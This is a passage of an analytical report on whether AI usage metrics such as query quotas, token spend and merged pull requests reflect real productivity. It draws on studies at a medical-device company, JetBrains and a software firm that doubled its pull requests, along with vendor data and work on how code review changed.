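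Lowering the monthly quota from 200 queries to 100 reduced the average number of queries per employee by only 29, or about 30%, because most employees had never been near 200. About 90% of the reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. The average number of useful queries showed no statistically detectable change.

That average combines two groups that reacted in opposite ways. Employees who had made between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota cut their use by about 59 queries a month, 20 of them useful. Everyone else made 14 more useful queries a month and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. Part of this contrast may be regression to the mean, since people selected for one busy month tend to have quieter ones later. Some of the 20 lost queries may also have been padding that the model misclassified as useful. Even so, the finding that the lower quota removed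 almost only padding holds for the workforce as a whole, but not for the people who had been filling the old quota.

Employees also asked better questions. The model scored each query from 1 to 10 for how closely it related to the person's job. A 10 meant a specific task, such as one involving a named product and a particular customer. Employees in the branches that switched had averaged about 15 such queries a month, and the lower quota added 11.5. They also wrote clearer prompts and more often asked the assistant to produce something, such as a translation or a revised text.

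With fewer queries to make, people may have taken more care over each. But the branches announced the new quota in notices or meetings, which may also have reminded staff what the assistant was for. First-time use rose briefly when branches switched. A reminder could explain that, but so could employees who had thought 200 queries were out of reach deciding they could manage 100.

Padding continued under the lower quota. In a given month, 11% of employees who used the assistant now made exactly 100 queries, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. More people exceeded the requirement than before, with 25% making over 110 queries.

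### Whether the branches were comparable

Each local personnel office decided how to read the memo, so branches were not assigned to the lower quota at random, and an office's reasons could be related to the results. For example, a branch with rising sales and overworked staff might have been quicker to adopt the lower quota. Sales there would have grown faster than elsewhere even if the quota had stayed the same.

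Gong and colleagues found no measured characteristic that predicted when a branch would switch. Employees at branches that switched had made more queries beforehand (88 a month, against 67 at branches that never switched), but with only 42 branches, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The researchers also found no sign that trends differed before the switch.

That check is weaker than it sounds because most of the branches that switched did so in July, only four months after the data begin, and there was no quota in the first of those months. Roth and colleagues warn that tests of earlier trends often have low statistical power, so they can miss real differences.

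In another check, the researchers allowed each branch its own straight-line trend. The estimated loss of useful queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7 a month and became marginally significant, and the share of the reduction that came from repeated or off-task queries fell from 90% to 73%. Those queries still account for most of the reduction, but useful queries may also have fallen. Although the main estimate of that loss was not statistically significant, its interval includes a loss of 14 a month, which would be more than a fifth of the useful queries employees in these branches had been making.

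Employees at branches with the old quota might also have heard about the lower one and cut back early, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But many of them still made about 200 queries, so the old quota evidently still mattered to them.

The results for padding held up in all of these checks. The researchers also shuffled the branches' switching dates 1,000 times, and the fall in repeated or off-task queries was much larger with the real dates than with almost any of the shuffled sets. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the test cannot exclude some other change that happened in the same branches at the same time.

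### The rise in sales

Monthly sales rose by 7% among salespeople whose branches lowered the quota. This is the most striking result, but also the least certain. The researchers had individual sales figures for more than 500 people, about a quarter of the company's sales staff, who worked in only eight branches. Salespeople at the same branch share a manager and a local market, so their figures provide far less information than those of 500 independent salespeople would.

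Gong and colleagues dealt with this by using a wild cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data by reweighting the leftover variation branch by branch. They found that chance alone would produce an effect this large about 3% of the time. Leaving out any one of the eight branches also made little difference. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to these methods, notes that the bootstrap can work remarkably well with few groups but sometimes performs very badly when very few of them received the treatment, usually by missing real effects. Gong and colleagues do not say how many of the eight sales branches switched.

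The size of the effect, a 7% rise in sales, is harder to accept. Salespeople made about 30 fewer queries a month under the lower quota. If each query took two minutes, they saved one hour in a working month of about 170 hours, or 0.6%. Assuming sales grow in proportion to hours worked, saved time alone could explain the 7% rise only if each query took about 24 minutes.

The researchers' own figures support this. When the same salesperson made one more repeated or off-task query in a month, their sales that month were 0.025% lower on average. At that rate, 28 fewer such queries would account for a 0.7% rise in sales, a tenth of the estimated effect. Even this link may not be causal, because salespeople have more time for idle questions in slow months.

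Better use of the assistant could explain some of the rest, and so could an end to the monthly rush, if it had kept salespeople from closing orders in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. Something else may also have improved at the branches that switched, and with only eight branches, a small change could produce a difference of a few percent. The evidence that the lower quota did not hurt sales is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised them by as much as 7%.

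In their earlier account, Gong, Li and Pu reported that salespeople who made more queries sold less, and concluded that padding had reduced the company's sales. That finding was only a correlation. In the later paper, the link between sales and total queries is too weak to distinguish from zero, and a clear pattern appears only when queries are split into useful and wasted ones.

### Whether a quota is better than none

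Every branch had a quota from April onward, so the study can compare a quota of 200 queries with one of 100, but it can't show whether the company would have done better with no quota. The surge in first-time users suggests that the original order achieved something. But if most of them would have stopped once the company stopped counting, it achieved little besides padded query counts.

Evidence from another Chinese company suggests that use can continue after a requirement ends. According to CUHK Business School, a researcher named Cao and three co-authors required sales staff at an online education company to use an AI tool for a limited time so that they could test it fairly. The researchers were surprised that the staff kept using it afterwards. The tool only suggested teachers for trial classes, so staff probably had less opportunity to pad their use than they would with an assistant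 that answers any question.

A randomized trial may give a clearer answer, because random assignment would remove the doubts about why some branches switched early. AEA RCT Registry's *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* (2026) describes a plan by researchers at Siemens, Harvard Business School and LMU Munich to divide about 1,500 engineering teams at a large manufacturer into three groups. One group would receive no incentive to use a new AI assistant, another would receive individual incentives, and the third would receive incentives for managers and teams.

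Padding could still count as success in the trial, because the main measures are how often engineers use the assistant and how many of its features they try. "Sustained adoption" is measured over the last four weeks of the three-month trial, while the incentives are still running. The researchers also plan to collect data for three months after the incentives end, when engineers would no longer have that reason to pad.

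## What an engineer's token spend says about output

At the medical-device company, a quota gave employees a reason to pad their token counts. JetBrains had no spending target, and its engineers chose how much to use coding agents. Even there, a November 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues found only a weak link between engineers' token use and their commits.

JetBrains had about 2,600 employees and an internal gateway that recorded every call to a coding agent. The researchers started with 584 engineers who had worked on one of the company's main products. They followed the 404 agent users among them for five weeks, from June 29 to August 2, 2026, and totaled each person's weekly tokens and commits.

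Another 178 engineers had no recorded agent use. In the seven weeks before the study, they made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 among the agent users. The difference could be due to chance, and some of the 178 may have used chatbots, which the gateway did not record. A ranking by tokens would still have put all 178 at the bottom.

### Comparing engineers and comparing weeks

Suppose an engineer uses 50 million tokens and makes 10 commits one week, then uses 100 million and makes 11 the next. A colleague uses 500 million tokens and makes 20 commits, then uses a billion and makes 22. The colleague uses ten times as many tokens as the first engineer and makes twice as many commits, but when either of them doubles their own token use, they make only 10% more commits. The colleague may make more commits regardless of token use, because they are more experienced or because their job consists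 of many small fixes.

A comparison between engineers mixes all such differences with whatever the tokens contribute. Comparing one engineer's weeks with each other removes every difference that stays the same from week to week. For this comparison, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

*log(expected tokens) = c + t + d · log(commits)*

Here *c* is the engineer's usual level and *t* is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that week, such as a new AI model. The elasticity *d* is the percentage change in tokens that goes with a 1% change in commits. If *d* were 1, an engineer would use twice the tokens in a week with twice the commits.

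### How closely tokens followed commits

The researchers estimated *d* at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. Since 2^0.26 is about 1.2, an engineer used about 20% more tokens in a week with twice their usual commits. When the researchers reversed the equation to estimate commits from tokens, the slope was 0.13, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. An engineer made about 10% more commits in a week with twice their usual tokens, and would make about 35% more with ten times their usual tokens, because 10^0.13 is 1.35.

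Both numbers can be small because tokens and commits are only loosely linked. If nothing else affected either count, and twice the commits went with 20% more tokens, then 20% more tokens would go with twice the commits. Heights are also loosely linked across generations, so very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, and very tall children tend to have parents shorter than themselves.

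The comparison between engineers gave a similar result. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as others made about 8% more commits, or about 30% more for ten times as many tokens.

The researchers sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits to see how much token use varied at the same level of output. Depending on the group, token use in a week at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that of a week at the 10th.

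Most of this variation came from lasting differences between people. Which engineer was using the tokens explained 79% of the variation in weekly use, although the researchers calculated that figure on the same data they used to fit the model. Commits, lines changed and two other measures of activity predicted 38% of the differences between engineers, but only 13% of the changes from one week to the next. Job role and team did not improve these predictions at all. Engineers with similar jobs on the same team evidently differed a great deal in how much they worked through agents.

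Two problems could have hidden a stronger link between tokens and work. First, commits are a noisy measure of work because developers divide their work into commits differently. When the researchers used only the variation in commits that also appeared in lines changed, *d* rose to 0.48, so twice the work went with about 40% more tokens, which is still far from proportional. Second, an engineer might use the tokens one week and commit the result the next. But in the daily records, tokens and commits were most closely related on the same day, and the link was gone after about four working days.

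### What a spending target might achieve

These results are associations, because the engineers chose how many tokens to use. In a busy week, an engineer may use more tokens and make more commits even if the agent adds little, which would make tokens look more productive than they are. An engineer stuck on a difficult fault may use many tokens and commit almost nothing, which would make tokens look less productive than they are.

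If the association were entirely causal, a target that doubled an engineer's token use would raise their commits by about 10%, with a range from 2% to 25%. The increase could easily be smaller in practice, because a target would also encourage engineers to use tokens unnecessarily.

JetBrains is also unusual because it builds AI coding tools, so some of the recorded use may have been engineers testing their own products. The engineers worked on a large, established codebase, and an agent may be more useful on a new one. Five weeks is a short time, especially since a new model arrived in the fourth week and accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks.

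The link may also become stronger as engineers hand more work to agents. The correlation between an engineer's weekly tokens and commits was 0.01 among the lightest users and 0.37 among the heaviest. Someone who writes most code by hand and occasionally asks an agent a question has little reason to use more tokens in a productive week. But tokens did not rise in proportion to commits in any group the researchers examined, including heavy users.

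### What the other tokens may have been for

Weeks without commits accounted for only 4% of all tokens. This figure can understate how many tokens went to work other than commits, because an engineer who makes one commit on Friday may have spent the rest of the week on research. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also estimated an upper limit. They used the way tokens rose with commits to predict how many tokens each engineer would use in a week with no commits. If an engineer uses 100 million tokens in an average week and the prediction is 40 million, 40% of that engineer's tokens do not vary with commits.

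The two best-fitting curves put this share at 39% and 42% across all engineers. Other curves gave figures as high as 89% but fitted the weeks without commits badly. The share was higher for people whose jobs produce fewer commits, at 50% for testers and 59% for interns.

Up to about two fifths of the tokens may therefore have gone to something other than the week's commits. This is an upper limit because it includes the baseline tokens needed to run an agent and tokens that helped engineers with code they wrote by hand. The rest could be useful work that leaves no commit or waste, and the gateway recorded nothing that would distinguish them.

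Long sessions explain part of the unusually high spending, because the transcript that the agent re-sends keeps growing. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits would predict, 31% of their calls came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks.

An anonymous company survey gives some idea of what people were doing, though the researchers could not link answers to the token records. It had 412 respondents, about 16% of employees. Technical staff completed 197 evaluations of the two main coding agents. Of the 167 that covered the past week's use, 63% mentioned coding and 89% mentioned at least one other activity.

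| Activity in the past week | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Coding | 63% |
| Processing and analysing data | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 49% |
| Research on a topic | 44% |
| Planning | 39% |
| Learning | 28% |
| Writing | 23% |

Some of this was work that people would not otherwise have attempted. One respondent fixed a fault in a system they knew nothing about. Another described a problem that would have taken weeks by hand, so the team would never have started on it. But when asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of respondents chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". A company may want a lot of this experimentation, but it would be hard to defend as a return on this quarter's AI budget.

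In 91% of the evaluations, respondents reported that the agent had saved them time that week, and the median saving was 10 hours, a quarter of a 40-hour week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which only 26% of developers reported saving ten hours or more, down from 68% a year earlier.

The high figure at JetBrains may partly reflect how people count time saved. Respondents who had used the agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped reported a median of 12 hours saved, while the others reported 4. The first group may have counted the hours those tasks would have taken them by hand. But an agent doesn't free any of a person's time by doing a task they would never have done; it produces extra output, which may or may not be worth having.

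Of the 67 respondents who gave a substantive answer about what had made them lose time, 49% named wrong or low-quality output, including answers that looked right but weren't. Almost a third of the technical agent users found that agents made their work more mentally demanding, although half found that agents made it less so.

AI use also took up other people's time. Of the 299 respondents who answered a question about colleagues' work, 55% had handled material they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled it (73% against 50%). The 10 hours do not account for this time, because the question about time saved covered only the respondent's own tool. The 1.6 hours may include time spent on careless human writing that respondents mistook for AI output.

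### Why cost per commit is not a return on investment

Some companies divide tokens, or their cost, by commits or merged pull requests. The JetBrains results show why this ratio is misleading, though it seems fairer than ranking people by tokens because it accounts for output and rewards using fewer tokens.

Suppose an engineer normally uses 100 million tokens and makes 10 commits in a week, or 10 million tokens per commit. In a week with 20 commits, the same engineer typically uses about 120 million tokens, or 6 million per commit. The ratio is 40% lower, but the engineer may not have become any better at using the agent. Perhaps the week's tasks were small, or a batch of work was ready at once. The ratio falls in busy weeks whenever *d* is below 1, because the tokens that do not vary with commits are spread over more commits.

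Tokens per commit is also an unreliable way to identify the engineers with the highest ratios. Agarwal and colleagues listed the 34 engineers with the most tokens per commit in the odd-numbered weeks, and only 17 of them were also in the top tenth in the even-numbered weeks. Even if tokens per commit did measure waste, a manager who spoke to everyone on the first list about it would have picked the wrong person about half the time.

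New models also change the number of tokens used per commit. At the same number of commits, a week spent entirely on a newly released model used 45% more tokens than a week without it. When developers moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, their effective weekly cost rose by 15 to 21%, according to Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work and AI use. The price per token was the same, but the new model split the same text into more tokens.

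Return on investment compares an investment's gains with its cost. Dividing the AI bill by all commits credits AI with every commit, including those people wrote by hand. Under this measure, a prototype that leads a team to drop a bad idea counts only as a cost.

Jellyfish calculates the return on tokens as

*(revenue per pull request − token cost per pull request) / token cost per pull request*

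In Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), the developers who spent least on AI used about $3 worth of tokens in a quarter, or $0.28 per merged pull request. If each pull request brings in $100, the formula gives these developers the highest return, 356 times their spending. But they can hardly have used AI for most of those pull requests with only $3 worth of tokens.

The ratio also leaves out the engineer's time, which usually costs far more than the tokens. The heaviest spenders in Jellyfish's data used $1,822 worth of tokens in the quarter and merged 23 pull requests on average, compared with 11 for the lightest. By token cost alone, the heavy spenders look hundreds of times more expensive per pull request. Adding a salary of $37,500 a quarter, Jellyfish's figure for a junior developer in the US, brings the cost per pull request to about $1,700 for the heavy spenders and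 $3,400 for the light ones. Including salary gives a fairer comparison, but neither calculation shows that the tokens caused the difference in output.

### What the vendors' data add

Jellyfish's figures cover far more ground than the JetBrains records, with 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, but they show a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that across Jellyfish's usage groups, ten times the spending goes with about 40% more output. For a company that had ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests, they calculate an increase of no more than 76% for the same rise in spending.

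A widely circulated version of Jellyfish's result makes heavy token use look more productive than the original does. WorkOS's *Nicholas Arcolano on why 10x the tokens buys only 2x the output* (2026), an interview with Jellyfish's head of research, reports that the top tenth of engineers are about twice as productive as the median and use ten times the tokens. In Jellyfish's original post, the tenfold difference is in tokens *per pull request*, at 69 million against 7 million. An engineer who merges twice as many pull requests and uses ten times the tokens on each one uses about twenty times as many tokens in total.

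Jellyfish discloses little about its method. It estimated costs from public prices for Claude, not from customers' bills, and does not say in its post whether it adjusted for differences in role or seniority. It also reports a cost of $89.32 per pull request, but dividing $1,822 by 23 pull requests gives $79. It may have averaged each developer's cost per pull request, or used slightly different groups for the two figures.

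In a later report covering 324 companies, Jellyfish concludes that a user's first million tokens yields about 11 pull requests and that further tokens yield almost none. The calculation compares groups of users with different levels of token use, so, like any comparison between engineers, it cannot establish what one person would gain from another million tokens. Jellyfish acknowledges that counting only merged pull requests misses prototypes and exploration, and that teams may use extra tokens because their companies reward it.

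The underlying records can support better research. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms, with help from Jellyfish, and sets out a difference-in-differences design based on when each firm adopted AI tools. It studies adoption, not token use.

Jellyfish sells a product for managing token costs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Yet Arcolano also defends token counts as a "pulse check", because someone with a very low count cannot be doing much with agents. That is reasonable, but at JetBrains a low count would have identified only the people who used agents little, which is different from identifying those who produced little.

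Another vendor, Larridin, uses billed spending instead of estimates and publishes confidence intervals. But Larridin's *The data behind AI‑powered work* (2026) includes only engineers who both shipped code and had billed AI use, so it leaves out anyone who had billed AI use but shipped no code. It also leaves out tokens covered by flat-fee plans.

Weave (2026) sells software that scores engineers' output, compares it with spending on AI, and sends prompts to cheaper models where it can. Weave explained at launch that a model estimates how long each pull request would have taken an expert engineer. This could account for the difference between a one-line fix and a new feature, which a simple count of pull requests would treat as equal. But the model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether it scores work higher when an AI writes 500 lines where 100 would do.

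Agarwal and colleagues report that merged output per dollar of AI spending, as measured by Weave, fell by about 70% during the first nine months of 2026. Output itself may have risen throughout. If a company quadruples its spending and output follows with the slope of 0.13 from JetBrains, output rises by 20%, because 4^0.13 is 1.2. Output per dollar then falls to 1.2/4, or 0.3 of what it was, which is a 70% drop. For a company whose engineers cost far more than their tokens, 20% more output could be well worth four times the AI bill, if the tokens caused the increase and the extra code was worth having.

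## What happened when a company set out to double merged pull requests

Merged pull requests are harder to pad than tokens, because a colleague normally has to approve each one. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses chose the number merged per engineer per month as the measure for a company-wide goal. Research and development staff were told by email to double engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI.

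*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis. Its developers had unlimited licences and tokens for AI coding tools. At first they mostly used the code editor Cursor, and from July 2025 they moved to Claude Code. The company was young and already keen on AI, so the researchers treat its results as close to the best an employer could expect.

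The company met the target early. Developers active in April 2026 opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

Over those months, the company also hired people, started new projects and automated more of its review process, and output rose even among developers with no recorded AI use. Comparing AI users with everyone else doesn't isolate the effect of AI either, because the early users were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools.

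He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer's output before and after first using AI. They included 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted an AI tool and 113 never did. Their preferred equation is

*log(pull requests) = α + γ + β₁A + β₂ log(1 + L) + ε*

*α* is the developer's usual output, and *γ* is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that month. *A* is 1 once the developer uses AI and 0 before, and *L* is the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month. *β₁* measures the one-time change in output when the developer starts using AI, and *β₂* measures how output grows with further use. *ε* is the remaining variation.

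Starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 12%. By April 2026, accumulated use had added about 31% on top of that, and 1.12 × 1.31 gives the preferred estimate of 1.46 times the original rate. A developer who used to open 20 pull requests a month would have opened about 22 after adopting AI and 29 by April 2026. The company-wide rise of 2.09 times would have meant 42.

The larger part of this estimate is also the less certain. Developers choose how much to use AI, and those with a lot to ship accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may lead to more AI use as well as result from it. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because the monthly adjustment removes any benefit of AI that reached everyone at once, such as faster automated review.

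The growth in gains with use also doesn't necessarily reflect months of learning. In the equation, each doubling of a developer's AI-written lines goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests, but the first doublings happen very quickly. An agent can write 1,000 lines in less than a day, and at that point the developer's predicted gain is 19% on top of the initial step. The equation fitted the data less well when the researchers replaced lines with months since first use. Other curves for accumulated use gave total gains of 40 to 59%.

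Two stricter methods give weaker results. Like the newer method in the query-quota study, they never use earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones.

| Calculation | Rise in pull requests | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 109% | Everything that changed |
| Same developer, one adjustment for the months after the target | 72% | Gain at April 2026 levels of use |
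| Same developer, a separate adjustment for every month | 46% | Gain at April 2026 levels of use (preferred) |
| Same developer, a separate adjustment for every month | 22% | Average over all months after first use |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 18%, not statistically significant | Average over all months after first use |
| Imputation method | 14%, marginally significant | Average over all months after first use |

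The last three figures should be lower than 46%, since they include months when developers had barely started using AI. But they also make it less clear that the gain grew steadily. A simple month-by-month analysis shows output reaching 1.99 times its old level nine months after adoption, which would suggest that individual developers had met the target through AI alone. With the monthly adjustment, the effect stays between about 1.2 and 1.4 times, depending on the method, and does not climb steadily.

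The strict methods may underestimate the effect. By early 2026 nearly everyone had adopted AI, which left few non-users for comparison, and some of those had in fact used it. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. A fair estimate of the gain is between 14% and 46%. The top of that range is slightly above the 40% or so that He and colleagues cite as the highest credible estimate from earlier field studies.

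The gain also depended on the age of the codebase. On the less strict calculation, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Developers of different seniority gained about equally. Managers' output rose by 86%, but they had written little code before.

### Whether developers padded their pull requests

Developers can inflate the number of pull requests without AI by splitting one change into several. If many had done so to meet the target, pull requests should have jumped soon after the June email, whether or not people used AI. The change after the email was small. In the simplest model, output was about 10% higher after it for reasons other than AI adoption. Once the model includes accumulated use, the difference is about −5% and too small to distinguish from zero.

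This timing makes an immediate, widespread rush to split pull requests unlikely, but it doesn't rule out padding that began when people got the tools. AI makes both real work and padding easier, since an agent can produce ten trivial clean-ups in the time a person needs for one. In the records, a developer who began padding with an agent's help would look the same as one who had become more productive.

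It is hard to tell what the target achieved, because Claude Code became available at the company the same summer and there was no similar company without a target to compare with. He and colleagues call the target a catalyst because a wave of adoption followed it.

The founders of Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, wrote to all staff in August 2025 asking them to double their productivity within a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code peaked at about 18% in June, before the letter, and had fallen to 8% by October. It rose from 18% in January 2026 to 65% in March, after the release of the model Claude Opus 4.6. The number of Claude Code users hardly changed over those months, but each used it more than three times as often. The better model therefore seems to have mattered more than the letter, although the founders also wrote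 to staff again in January and moved engineers to new projects.

The size of pull requests is a more direct check for splitting. Splitting work into more pull requests makes each one smaller and leaves the total code unchanged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Lines changed per developer rose from about 5,200 a month to 12,500, an increase that splitting alone cannot produce.

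Splitting work into more pull requests while writing wordier code could raise both the number and the size of pull requests without any extra work getting done. Suppose a job used to take 70 lines, in two pull requests of 35. With AI, the same job might take 244 lines, submitted as four pull requests of 61. AI would have to be three and a half times as wordy for that, which is a lot, but some wordiness is likely, since pull requests gained lines without touching more files. With the stricter monthly adjustment, the rise in total lines after first use is also too small to distinguish from zero.

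A third way to look for padding is to check the kind of work the additional pull requests contained. If developers had filled their quota with easy chores, maintenance such as updating dependencies (the outside code that a program relies on) should have grown fastest. He and colleagues used titles and branch names to sort pull requests by type of work. They then compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output to estimate how much each type had grown by April 2026.

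| Type of pull request | Early 2025, per developer per month | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 5.8 | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.9 | 2.6 times |
| Maintenance | 3.5 | 1.9 times |
| Unclassified | 8.3 | 1.2 times |
| All | 21.2 | 1.8 times |

Maintenance grew at about the average rate, so it does not explain the increase. The pull request titles don't show whether a feature was worth building, and AI tools tend to write titles that are easier to classify. Bug fixes may have grown because developers cleared a backlog of old faults, or because they were repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but the researchers had no access to it.

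Developers could also have met the target by working longer. To check this, He and colleagues used the times of commits, reviews and new pull requests. The average developer was active on 15 days a month in April 2026, up from 14, while pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Extra days explain at most about a fifth of the estimated gain. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. Developers did work somewhat more, but most of the gain came from merging more on the days they already worked. Timestamps cannot show how hard they worked between the first and last events of a day.

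These checks make crude padding an unlikely explanation for most of the rise. None of them measures the code's value, so a feature that no customer ever used could pass all four. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate real acceleration from inflation, and suggest comparing the company with similar ones that adopted AI without making pull requests an official target.

### What the company paid

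Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of the average developer's 44 pull requests that month were due to AI, at roughly $61 each. The $856 is about 7% of the $12,500 a month that Jellyfish assumes for a junior developer's salary. The tokens were therefore cheap if the additional pull requests were worth roughly as much as the old ones.

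The larger burden fell on reviewers. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times as the company also added developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests merged without human review grew even faster than these percentages, because the total was growing too. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

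When people still reviewed pull requests, they were also less likely to comment. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

Pull requests that were reviewed thoroughly took longer to finish. Among those that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge and a peak of 114. The figure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, but only because more of them were completed without human comments.

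The company had thus met its output target largely with real work, but part of the work had shifted to reviewers, whom the target did not cover. A pull request merged after a silent approval counted as much as one merged after an hour of discussion, and that hour added nothing to the reviewer's own count. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the developer who divides the week between features and review, except that the company could hand much of the neglected reviewing to a machine.

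Reviewers elsewhere describe the same strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Reviews that were less thorough than the respondent wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One interviewee said that a count, such as merging three pull requests a week, might carry more weight in performance reviews. Another said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Fewer than one in ten people invited answered the survey, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to reply.

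Many of these developers used AI to review code. Of those who did, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But they found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Newman and colleagues suspect that reviewers turn to AI because they are overloaded, which would hide some of its benefit.

Review can also decline without a corporate target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects up to mid-2026 and found that human review declined as signs of automation increased. For contributors who run fleets of agents, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a formal review by another person, compared with about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. At the company with the doubling target, the volume of AI-written code may therefore have affected review as much as the target did.

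### Why steady reverts are weak evidence of quality

Developers can revert a merged change that causes trouble, which restores the earlier code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers reverted stayed flat or fell slightly while review shifted to machines, and the share they merged hardly changed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slower decline.

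The revert rate can stay the same while faults increase, because developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 4% of merged pull requests contain a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If weaker review then raises the share with serious faults to 8%, but developers revert only a quarter of those because fewer people know the code well enough to spot the faults, the revert rate is still 2%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes practitioners who disagree about whether automated review harms code quality, but concludes that it undermines shared knowledge of the code.

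Agents also give developers an alternative to reverting. If an agent can write a repair in ten minutes, the developer may prefer to merge that, and the fault then appears in the records as one more productive bug fix. To find such repairs, He and colleagues checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same codebase within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. But a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The test cannot tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change, and about 45% of all pull requests were followed by a bug fix within a week. It also misses faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced months later.

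Comparisons between types of change can also mislead because people choose which changes to give to the machine. For example, Meta has a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and that the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system accepts only changes that pass a series of safety rules, a risk-prediction model and a review by a language model, so they would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too. The result supports automating the review of safe changes, and Meta sends the riskier ones to people.

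A steady revert rate can also hide a growing number of failures, since 3.1 times as many pull requests means about three times as many reverts. Honeycomb counted incidents, which are closer to what customers experience. It averaged 18.5 a quarter in 2024, then had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. That last figure is 2.9 times the 2024 average, while merged pull requests had risen about 2.5 times. None of the incidents was spectacular, but the company describes strain on the teams that dealt with them.

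Intercom, which makes customer service software, set a target of doubling its merged pull requests. Fin's *2×*, an April 2026 account of the effort, reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months even though releases doubled. The company's own code quality score declined for a long period as AI wrote more of the code, and had only recently begun to recover. AI was already approving 19% of merged pull requests without a human reviewer, mostly changes of 20 lines or fewer, and the company wanted to pass 50% by the end of April.

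The spread of automatic approval also makes merged pull requests a worse target. When an agent writes a small change and another program approves it, a developer can raise the count almost as easily as they can use up tokens.

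## Whether AI coding tools make developers faster

Merged pull requests can rise for reasons other than speed, so a more direct measure is how long the same piece of work takes with AI and without it. A developer can't do the same task for the first time both ways, so researchers have to estimate one of the two times. Some randomly assign when developers may use AI, others compare records of use, and many ask developers for an estimate. Differences in method explain much of the disagreement between the results, and the age of the tools explains much of the rest.

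### Trials that assign AI at random

If a random draw decides who gets an AI tool, the people with and without it should be about equally skilled and do similar work. A later difference in output is then probably due to the tool.

Zheyuan Cui and five co-authors analysed three experiments with GitHub Copilot, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The experiments ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly suggested how to complete the code a developer was typing. Microsoft and Accenture each gave Copilot to a random group of developers and made the others wait seven months at Microsoft and four at Accenture. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to everyone within two months, but some teams started up to six weeks before others.

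Access to Copilot raised the number of tasks that developers completed each week by 26%, averaged over the three companies. Recent hires and junior developers gained 27 to 39%, while senior developers gained 8 to 13%. The researchers could not see the code, so they do not know whether its quality changed. Use was optional, and only about 60% of developers had adopted the tool after a year.

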